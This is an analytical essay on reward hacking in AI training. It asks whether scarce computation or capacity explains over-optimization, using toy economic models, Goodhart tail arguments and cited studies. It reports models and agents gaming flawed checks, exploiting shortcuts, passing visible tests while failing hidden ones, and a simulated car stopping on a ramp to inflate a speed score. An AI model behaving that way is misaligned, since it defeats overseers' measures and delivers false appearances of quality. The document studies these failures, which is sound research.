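A model with plenty of spare parameters could still run short of computation, which Wang and Huang treat as the scarce resource when they apply the multitask model to AI. Each answer uses some of a finite supply, so in their view, using more of it to improve one quality of an answer leaves less for the others. From this they argue that reward hacking, the pursuit of a high score without the quality that the score stands for, persists under any training method as long as evaluation is incomplete.

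### A budget instead of effort cost

In their model, an output has N qualities, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a budget B among the qualities, in amounts e₁ to e_N that must satisfy Σeᵢ ≤ B. Quality i equals gᵢ(eᵢ), which rises with eᵢ at every level, though ever more slowly. The principal values each unit of quality i at wᵢ, while the agent acts as if that unit had an effective weight w̃ᵢ:

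- w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers quality i
- w̃ᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not

Here rᵢ is the weight of quality i in the reward. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the principal's own values. Wang and Huang would estimate λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. The term (1 − λ)wᵢ has the same role as a worker's taste for unpaid work.

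Their first proposition is that an unmeasured quality never gets more than the principal would give it, and that the total value falls short of the best possible. The proof compares two divisions of the same budget. In the principal's best division, wᵢgᵢ′(eᵢ) equals a shadow price μ for every quality that gets a share. The agent's division satisfies the same condition with w̃ᵢ in place of wᵢ and its own shadow price. Only the proportions between the weights matter, and the ratio w̃ᵢ/wᵢ is lowest, at 1 − λ, for the unmeasured qualities. If the agent gave one of these more than the principal would, the agent's shadow price would have to be so low that every other quality got more too, and the total allocated would exceed the budget B.

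Wang and Huang overstate the problem by treating a single overall score as covering only one quality. If a single score added up all N qualities with the right weights, the agent would divide its resources among them as the principal would. The distortion comes from qualities that do not affect any score, however many scores the evaluation reports.

### When a larger budget helps

Suppose there are two qualities, √e₁ and √e₂, which the principal values equally, and the evaluation covers only the first. With w₁ = w₂ = r₁ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. The agent equates the weighted marginal returns, 1/(2√e₁) and 0.5/(2√e₂), so e₁ is four times e₂. The agent therefore spends 80% of the budget on the first quality and 20% on the second, whereas the principal would split it evenly.

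The agent's division is worth √(0.8B) + √(0.2B) = 1.342√B, and the principal's is worth 1.414√B. The loss is therefore about 5 per cent at every B, even though the shadow price of the budget falls towards zero as B grows. A larger budget improves the unmeasured quality, which at 2.5B is as good as the principal's division would have made it at B. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* contains a similar result. In its model the budget is the computation a system may use on a request, and enlarging it scales up the output without changing the mixtures of qualities that a designer can obtain.

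The result changes if quality has a ceiling. Suppose each quality equals √e until it reaches 10, at e = 100, and more effort adds nothing after that.

| Budget B | Measured share, with ceiling | Unmeasured share, with ceiling | Loss with ceiling | Loss without ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 125 | 100 | 25 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| 175 | 100 | 75 | 0.3% | 5.1% |
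| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 5.1% |

Once the measured quality reaches its ceiling, every further unit of the budget goes to the unmeasured one, and the distortion is gone when the budget reaches 200. A ceiling on the unmeasured quality alone would also remove the distortion, but only at a budget of 500.

Wang and Huang assume that more effort always improves quality, which rules out a hard ceiling. Quality can still approach a ceiling without reaching it, and the loss then almost disappears as B grows. If each quality is 1 − exp(−e), the same weights produce a loss of 3.5 per cent at B = 2 and 0.04 per cent at B = 10. They prove only that the loss is above zero, so it can be negligible. Whether scale helps therefore depends on whether quality saturates. The correctness of a sum saturates, but the thoroughness of a literature search may keep improving for a very long time.

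A ceiling helps only if the unmeasured quality has some weight. If λ were 1, the agent would have no reason to use the spare budget on that quality, and this neglect could leave half of the attainable value missing at any budget of 200 or more.

### From finite computation to competing qualities

The example assumes that each unit of computation serves one quality or the other, but in a language model the calculation behind each word contributes to its accuracy, tone and clarity together. The total amount of computation isn't fixed either, because a model can usually write a longer answer. The developer will stop the model eventually, but that limit has a shadow price of zero for any answer that ends before reaching it.

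Wang and Huang partly concede this. They note that reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence, so work that the reward directs toward a measured quality can also benefit an unmeasured one. But they maintain that underinvestment persists as long as some unmeasured quality is imperfectly correlated with all the measured ones.

That claim is too strong. Suppose the measured quality is √e₁ and the unmeasured one is √(e₂ + ½e₁), so that work on the first counts half as much toward the second as direct work does. A principal who values both equally would put the whole budget into the first, and so would an agent who weights them 1 and 0.5. The principal therefore loses nothing, even though the two qualities are far from perfectly correlated. If the spillover is one fifth instead of one half, the loss is 3.5 per cent.

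There is also evidence that correctness saturates as computation grows. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 models and finds that accuracy levels off with moderate computation on easier mathematics benchmarks and with much more on harder ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports diminishing returns to additional reasoning and tracks cases where it changes an answer for better or worse. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) finds that, in three models trained by reinforcement learning, the accuracy of individual answers rises and then falls as outputs get longer. The accuracy of the most common answer keeps rising, so whether accuracy has a ceiling can depend on how a developer uses the outputs. All three papers measure correctness, which developers commonly reward, so they don't show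 whether unrewarded qualities also saturate.

### Reasoning length

Putting several problems in one prompt directly tests whether tasks compete for computation. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected problems that a model had solved alone in all three attempts, then combined up to 20 in a single prompt. Accuracy fell on most datasets. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions when a prompt contained ten of them.

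In the open models, where Li and colleagues could examine the reasoning, the amount per problem fell roughly as k to the power −0.54, where k is the number of problems in the prompt and the exponent is the median across models and datasets. At that rate, a problem that shares a prompt with nine others gets about 29 per cent of its usual reasoning, while the total rises to about 2.9 times the amount for one problem. The total therefore grows with k instead of staying at a fixed B, but too slowly to keep every problem at its usual level.

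Adding a task thus leaves less reasoning for the others, although no external limit forces this, since most responses used less than a quarter of the space available. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss of accuracy in a test of 34 models, and raising the maximum output from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference. The models seem to have learned in training to limit their reasoning this way, although Li and colleagues do not know the cause. A developer can avoid the problem by sending each task separately.

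The losses follow the same pattern as the ceiling example. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on school mathematics barely changed, from 96.20 per cent with one problem per prompt to 96.16 per cent with several, because easy problems normally get more reasoning than they need. On competition problems it fell from 81.7 to 52.5 per cent. Li and colleagues found that models cut the reasoning on long and short problems by about the same proportion, which leaves the long ones with too little.

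It is less clear whether models divide this budget according to reward. Li and colleagues cite 2026 work by Fan and others in which models often reasoned more about earlier questions than about those worth more points. However, points announced in a prompt are not a training reward, and training does affect how models divide the budget. Pan and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a version trained further to reason briefly. The briefer version scored lower on single problems (88.2 per cent against 93.0) but much higher with nine problems in a prompt (66.0 per cent against 49.4).

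### Several qualities in one answer

Results from separate problems are only a rough guide to how the qualities of a single answer compete. Vasileva (2026) tests this more directly in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asking 15 models for short texts that satisfy up to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. The average pass rate fell from 72 per cent with one constraint to 41 per cent with eight, and each added constraint reduced it to about 92 per cent of its previous level.

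If the constraints were competing for a fixed budget within each answer, success on one should make failure on another more likely. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, with a negative correlation for only one of 601 pairs. This is evidence against direct competition, but it isn't conclusive, because prompts that are hard in every respect could hide it. A simpler explanation for the decline is that every constraint rules out some texts, which would make the task harder even for a writer with unlimited computation.

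Answer length can be scarce because readers have limited time. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions, some based on false stories, with and without an instruction to be brief. The instruction reduced resistance to misinformation by up to 20 per cent, and the effect was statistically significant in 11 models. Correcting a false premise takes words that a short answer may not have room for. A larger model might need fewer words to correct it, but the reader's time would still limit the answer's length.

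A training penalty on length ties this scarcity to reward. In a common version described by *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer of l tokens receives a reward of 1 − γl and a wrong one receives nothing. If γ is 0.0001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens receives 0.80, and adding a 500-token explanation that the grader ignores lowers this to 0.75. Training then favours removing the explanation, whatever the model's size. The penalty therefore passes all three tests for a substitute for effort cost, as long as the developer keeps it. *Think Dense, Not Long* also reports that simple penalties like this often lower accuracy.

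More computation also fails to ease some conflicts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without a reasoning stage on harmful and harmless requests. No model consistently became both harder to misuse and less prone to needless refusals. Reasoning mostly made models better at one and worse at the other, as one would expect if the difficulty were deciding which requests to refuse rather than a shortage of computation.

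### Distance from the starting model

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to limit how far training moves the model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says researchers study how best to spend a "KL budget".

For small changes, this budget behaves like the one in the √e example. Suppose two unrelated qualities each appear in half of a model's answers. Raising the frequency of one from 0.5 to 0.5 + x uses about 2x² of divergence, so the gain is the square root of half the divergence used. The divergences for unrelated qualities add up. With effective weights of 1 and 0.5, training again uses 80 per cent of the budget on the first quality. Each gain stops once the quality appears in every answer, which takes ln 2, or about 0.69, of divergence, so a budget of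 1.39 covers both.

Yet the budget applies only to changes. If the second quality has no reward, it stays at 0.5 and uses none of the budget. A distance limit can hold back an improvement, but it doesn't lower a quality that the reward ignores. If the rewarded behaviour is negatively related to another quality, a tight limit protects that quality, which can fall further as the limit is loosened. With capacity, by contrast, a looser limit reduces the harm.

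*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) shows that moving a model away from its starting point can do harm. As training made one of two opposing behaviours the default, models became worse at following and recognizing the other. The penalty that limits this movement is also optional. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), which adapts base models to a specialist domain by reinforcement learning alone, leaves it out of its main training runs. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 and found similar reward hacking at every weight. With a weight of 0, the model could move any distance without penalty, so a shortage of permitted distance can't explain the reward hacking in that run.

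### Training data and developers' attention

The proportions of a training mixture must add up to 100 per cent, so a larger share for programming means a smaller one for everything else. But a developer with enough computing power can add data for one task without removing any from another. When the total amount of data is fixed, tasks do compete for it, as they did in the translation models trained with a small share of Spanish.

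Unlike effort, which the agent divides itself, this resource is divided by the developer in most training runs. The developer sets the mixture in advance, so a higher reward for correct programs does not reduce the number of poems the model is trained on. Like the school timetable, the mixture responds to reward only if a person or an automatic rule changes it to improve the score.

More data also reduces the harm from a bad data mixture. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss on each of two equally valued tasks is D^−0.3, where D is that task's data. An 80:20 split then makes the combined avoidable loss about 9 per cent higher than an even split does, whatever the total amount of data. Ten times as much data halves the avoidable loss under either split, so it also halves the absolute gap between them. Making the model larger without adding data does not reduce this gap.

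Developers' own time is scarcer, and the original theory applies to it directly because developers are people, with real effort costs. At a town hall in late January 2026, a questioner told Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that users found GPT-5.2's writing harder to read than that of the earlier GPT-4.5. Altman replied that the company had "screwed that up". Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports him saying that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. He said the company had "limited bandwidth" and sometimes neglected one thing while focusing on another. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) adds that the remark came after weeks of complaints.

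The bandwidth Altman referred to was the company's. His account does not establish that GPT-5.2 lacked the capacity to write well, or that training on code had overwritten that ability. A model with spare capacity would draw the same complaints if the company had done less work on writing data or checked style less carefully. Altman expected later versions of GPT-5 to write better than GPT-4.5, and thought that even models made for coding should write well, which suggests he saw no lasting conflict between the two skills. One way to test for a conflict would be to reward good writing in the same model and see whether its coding got worse.

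Wang and Huang describe a related shortage in the work of building evaluations. If an AI agent can use T tools and every pair of tools can interact, its work has at least T + T(T − 1)/2 qualities that can be good or bad. That is 55 for 10 tools and 5,050 for 100. A team that can build five checks per tool covers 91 per cent of these qualities with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100. Their general result is that coverage tends to zero unless spending on evaluation keeps pace with the square of the number of tools. The agent may then neglect the unchecked qualities.

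### Limits in the world

Tasks can also compete for limited resources in whatever a system acts on. An agent told to cut a factory's costs can save money by spending less on maintenance, and the trade-off between savings and safety comes from the factory's budget. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about such cases.

The model represents the world as L attributes that a human values, s₁ to s_L. Resources are limited: any state must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute, so more of one attribute eventually requires less of another. A robot pursues a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The model assumes only that the robot eventually raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows. It does not limit the robot's capacity or include a cost of effort.

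If this process settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce one further and use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy. The main theorem gives two conditions under which pursuing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than any chosen level of utility. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough.

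For example, suppose two attributes must satisfy exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) ≤ 2, both start at 0, and the human values their sum. The proxy includes only s₁. Raising s₁ to 0.60 forces s₂ down to −1.7, and raising it to 0.69 forces s₂ down to −5.1. As s₁ approaches its upper limit of ln 2, about 0.693, s₂ falls without limit, so the last small gains in the proxy cause most of the harm.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a content recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can total at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As these rise together, utility climbs to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at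 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

If eᵢ stands for the square of attribute i, this is the √e example again, with a budget of 100 and no weight on the unmentioned attributes. The final loss is 29 per cent of the best attainable utility, and would be the same share with a budget of 400. The loss goes no further because negative values also use up the budget here. The theorem's unlimited harm requires attributes that free more resources the further they fall.

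The theorem assumes that attributes compete, so it does not apply where improving one improves the rest. It also has little relevance to a model that only answers questions and has few resources to reallocate. Where the theorem does apply, extra capacity does not solve the problem, because a more capable system can reach the harmful end state more reliably.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to require the robot to leave every attribute not mentioned in the proxy unchanged. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but someone has to know what those attributes are. The second is for the human to revise the proxy as the world changes. The proxy should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources used. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1/(2sᵢ), which at the start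 is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two, so the original proxy is right at first. By the time all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the human should stop the system. Revising the proxy works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the human to respond. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem among works that propose limiting how strongly a system optimizes.

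## What happens when a measured reward is optimized harder?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, optimizing an incomplete measure does harm because the world's resources are limited. But a proxy reward can also mislead when nothing is scarce. We can see how by holding the model fixed and varying only the optimization strength, meaning how hard training or search maximizes the proxy.

The simplest way to optimize a measured reward harder is best-of-n sampling. The model generates n answers to the same request, a scoring system rates them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimization. Because the model's parameters never change, no skill can overwrite another, so any harm must come from the choice among answers.

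### How selection favours errors

An answer's score is U = V + X, where V is its true quality and X is the error in the measure. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the measure overrates it. Keeping only high-scoring answers therefore selects for both high V and high X, in proportions that depend on how quickly large values of each become rare.

Suppose one answer in ten has a quality of at least 1, one in a hundred has a quality of at least 2, and each further point makes such answers ten times rarer. Another one in a hundred has zero quality but an error of at least 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, no answer has both quality and error. If the errors have a light tail, each extra point of error also makes them ten times rarer. If they have a heavy tail, errors become rarer much more slowly as they get larger, and in the table, doubling an error's size makes it only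 four times rarer.

| Lowest score accepted | Errors among accepted answers, light tail | Average quality, light tail | Errors among accepted answers, heavy tail | Average quality, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.3 | 9% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 9% | 2.2 | 20% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 9% | 3.1 | 53% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 9% | 4.0 | 86% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 9% | 4.9 | 98% | 0.1 |

A stricter threshold always gives better answers when the tails are light. With heavy tails, quality improves only up to a threshold of about 2. Beyond that, over-optimization sets in, and quality falls while the scores keep rising.

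Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both cases for errors that are independent of quality. If the errors' tail is heavy enough compared with that of quality, the average quality of accepted answers falls back to that of unselected answers as the threshold rises. If the errors' tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without bound. They also show that penalizing distance from the starting model does not solve the problem of heavy tails. Some models can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, because making very large errors slightly more frequent is enough to raise the average. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids this severe form of the problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed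 rewards.

Score still rises faster than quality when the error has a light tail. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, half of any gain in score is error, so an answer that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better. Similarly, stronger incentive pay leads Holmström's worker with separate costs to do both more real work and more manipulation.

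Independence is a strong assumption, and without it even light tails can do harm. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of both groups follow normal distributions, and right answers have the higher average. With few samples, this average usually decides which answer wins. With many, the most extreme score wins, and it tends to come from the group whose scores vary more. If that is the wrong answers, their best score catches up with that of the right answers at about

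n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, n* is about 3,000. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead, it is about 7. Far beyond n*, the chance of choosing a right answer falls towards zero.

### Cases the measure never covered

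Errors can also grow as the search moves towards answers unlike those in the training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If a reward model (also called a preference model) learned from comparisons in which longer answers were usually better, it may treat longer as always better. Strong optimization then produces answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer makes an answer better. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes this as a general pattern in which optimization pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

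Indirect evidence suggests that this second mechanism matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models were consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. If such errors were also independent of quality, stronger optimization should keep improving quality, but Gao and colleagues found that it does not.

### The experiment of 2022

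Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgments, which cost too much to collect at every stage of optimization. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers and always chose the one it scored higher. The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons this way and used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold model took no part in the optimization, so its score served as the measure of true quality.

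They measured optimization strength by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting one. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 at 1,000 samples. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed two curves:

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

In both curves, α governs the early gain and β the later decline, and both values depend on the method and the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-n would give the best answers at about 150 samples, but the gain would not disappear completely until 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then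 correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline, and so most of β, to the proxy's failures outside its training data. Selecting random errors instead affects α, making it smaller than the slope of the proxy score.

Larger proxies gave better results. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every proxy size while β fell smoothly as size increased, so quality peaked later and at a higher level. More comparisons also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Penalizing distance from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the quality reached at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

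In the test most relevant to capacity, Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment but optimized a larger language model, with 6 billion parameters. It started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Its quality peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. If quality had fallen because rewarded features were crowding others out of a full network, it should have fallen less or later in a network five times as large. The larger model also did not over-optimize sooner, as it might have if greater ability made it better at finding the proxy's errors.

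That evidence covers only two model sizes, both small by current standards. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for language models of up to 32 billion parameters, whose responses were graded by a weaker model against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that the grader newly credited during training, the share credited wrongly started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes tested.

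### Preference data and the size of the reward model

Later work has extended the curves and revised the explanation of what makes a proxy safe to optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The true gain cannot exceed

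σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of m normally distributed values lies at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization has no more information about quality to use and can only fit the proxy's errors. The limit rises very slowly with data. Doubling the gain takes about the fourth power of M, or a trillion comparisons instead of a thousand.

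Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, again standing in for people, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M. A curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

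The benefit of larger reward models also depends on how developers train them. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one flawed. In most pairs, the two answers were written to look equally good. The table shows how often each model gave the good answer the higher score.

| Reward model | Parameters | Good answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
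| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 67.5% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 billion | 70.0% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 74.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8 billion | 71.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20 billion | 79.9% |

The largest model does worse than one of the 3-billion-parameter models and one of the 8-billion-parameter ones. This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because Gao and colleagues gave all their proxies the same kind of training, whereas these eight come from several developers. The two InternLM2 models improve with size, from 70.0 to 79.9 per cent, but the two 8-billion-parameter models differ by more than those 9.9 points. Liu and colleagues also made the reward models more robust without enlarging them. They removed the directions associated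 with each model's mistakes from its final scoring step, which raised accuracy on the targeted kinds of flaw by an average of 21.1 points. However, the test used fixed pairs, and a reward model that does well on those may still fail when a language model is optimized against it.

### Errors in automatic checks

Programs that check answers in mathematics and programming can be wrong too. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a flawed checker accepted 69.5 per cent of a model's answers before reinforcement learning, when 30.5 per cent of all answers were correct. After 20 rounds of training, it accepted 99.4 per cent, and only 2.2 per cent of all answers were correct. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so training had many errors to amplify. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task in which researchers could calculate the true reward exactly.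 In every replication run, training against an over-generous checker produced lower true reward than training on the exact reward.

Random errors in a checker do less harm than systematic ones because they don't reliably favour any particular kind of answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of studies of these errors, reports that random errors delay learning or lower the final result as long as the checker still favours right answers over wrong ones. Systematic errors have more varied effects. True reward may level off or fall while the proxy rises, and in one study leaky tests inflated the training reward but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

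### Two models of the same size

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often 13 models from 2024 and 2025 took shortcuts available in tasks such as processing data and speeding up programs. The most useful comparison here is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture, pretraining and number of parameters (671 billion). V3's later training was mainly supervised, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning. V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6 per cent of cases (95 per cent interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5).

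R1-Zero also completed slightly more tasks correctly, 81.2 per cent against 77.8. By the earlier estimates, its training rewards carried at most about a hundred-thousandth of the information that its 671 billion parameters can hold, so limited capacity seems unlikely to explain the difference in exploit rates.

The comparison is observational, since the two models differ in their whole later training, and two data points are too few to show the shape of the relationship. Other companies' models follow the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9 per cent, and its reasoning models, which had more reinforcement learning, had rates of 6.8 to 11.8 per cent. But the amount of reinforcement learning doesn't determine the rate by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained with reinforcement learning, and their rates were zero on the standard tasks. When Thaman made the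 honest work harder and left the shortcuts as they were, every model's rate rose, to 1.8 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, 1.2 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 22.3 per cent for R1-Zero. Closing off the shortcuts cut the average rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent and left task success almost unchanged.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tracked exploit rates through the stages of training. Reinforcement learning alone led only two of eight models to exploit a flawed test of arithmetic puzzles. Several others began to do so after a supervised stage in which 1.2 per cent of the examples contained exploits. Exploitation also spread to a separate programming benchmark, where the share of passing solutions that were exploits rose over the two stages together from 4 to 41 per cent in one model and from 3 to 38 per cent in another. Reinforcement learning thus amplifies tendencies from earlier training,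 although *SimHack* (2026) found that a higher initial rate of exploitation doesn't necessarily make exploitation take over sooner.

Khalifa and colleagues describe exploitation as displacing genuine reasoning, but their results show that limited capacity was not the cause. One 7-billion-parameter model ended up exploiting the test in 96 per cent of cases. When the researchers removed the exploits from the supervised examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, the model solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles honestly, so it had enough capacity for the skill.

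### Why spare capacity does not help

Over-optimization can occur even without a network. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with only five possible answers. Their true qualities are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and they start with frequencies of 50, 30, 16, 3.5 and 0.5 per cent. The measure scores them 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00, so it badly overrates the two rarest. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

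| Samples | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Selection finds the answer of quality 0.9 when there are few samples, but with many it nearly always finds the worthless answer that scores highest. Wahi also considers an optimizer that can produce any mixture of the five answers, which is as much flexibility as a model could have. As optimization strengthens, true quality rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Which answers the measure misjudges matters more than the size of the error. Overrating every answer by the same amount does no harm because the ranking stays the same, but if the measure greatly overrates the most common answer, quality can fall from the start.

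Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same rise and fall in true reward in 19.3 per cent of their experiments on small decision problems, such as crossing a grid. They solved these with value iteration, which calculates the value of every state directly and needs no neural network. The percentage depends on how they generated the proxies, so it doesn't predict how often real training will go wrong. In their geometric explanation, the possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and optimizing the proxy first moves the agent straight towards the surface. There the agent has to turn and follow a face, which may lead away from the true goal. The agent does face a trade-off, because it cannot take two actions at once, but a larger network would not remove it.

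Weaker optimization can therefore help here too, although it frees no resource for unrewarded work. Stopping early ends the search before the measure's errors determine the outcome, and Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, the safe amount of optimization depends on how many comparisons the measure is based on, but not on the size of the model being optimized.

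## Do larger models exploit flawed measures more or less?

If rewarded tasks crowd out unrewarded ones because a network has limited capacity, a larger network trained on the same flawed measure should lose less performance on the tasks the measure leaves out. But a larger network may also be better at finding the measure's flaws, in which case it should lose more. Experiments have produced both results.

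### Simulated agents in 2022

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four simulated environments in which the proxy reward differed from the true one. Agents drove in traffic, responded to an epidemic, controlled a patient's blood glucose or played an Atari game. The researchers made the agents more capable by enlarging the network, giving them finer control over their actions, reducing the noise in their observations or training them for longer. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

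In one traffic task, the agent drives a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars, while the true goal is a short average journey. Small networks merged, but larger ones stopped on the ramp, which can produce a higher average speed. Suppose nine cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and would slow to 25 if a tenth car merged. The average speed is 25 if the tenth car merges and 27 if it stops on the ramp, although its driver then never arrives.

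In some of these cases, the agent's behaviour became qualitatively different beyond a certain level of capability and the true reward fell sharply, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning.

Limited capacity predicts that larger models should exploit flawed measures less. The small network merged because it hadn't learned the higher-scoring manoeuvre, not because it had room to represent the tenth driver's journey. Longer training and clearer observations also add no parameters, so the harm they did must come from greater skill at raising the proxy.

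### Coding agents and hidden tests

Four years later, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite trend in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, and could revise its program until it passed them, but a second set of tests stayed hidden. For a database, the specification requires query features to work both separately and together. The visible tests check each type of feature separately, while the hidden ones combine several in one query.

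The measure of exploitation is the gap in pass rates, which is the share of visible tests a model passed minus the share of hidden tests it passed. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, passed more of the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had a gap above zero. MMLU scores are only a rough guide to size, since models with the same number of parameters can have very different scores.

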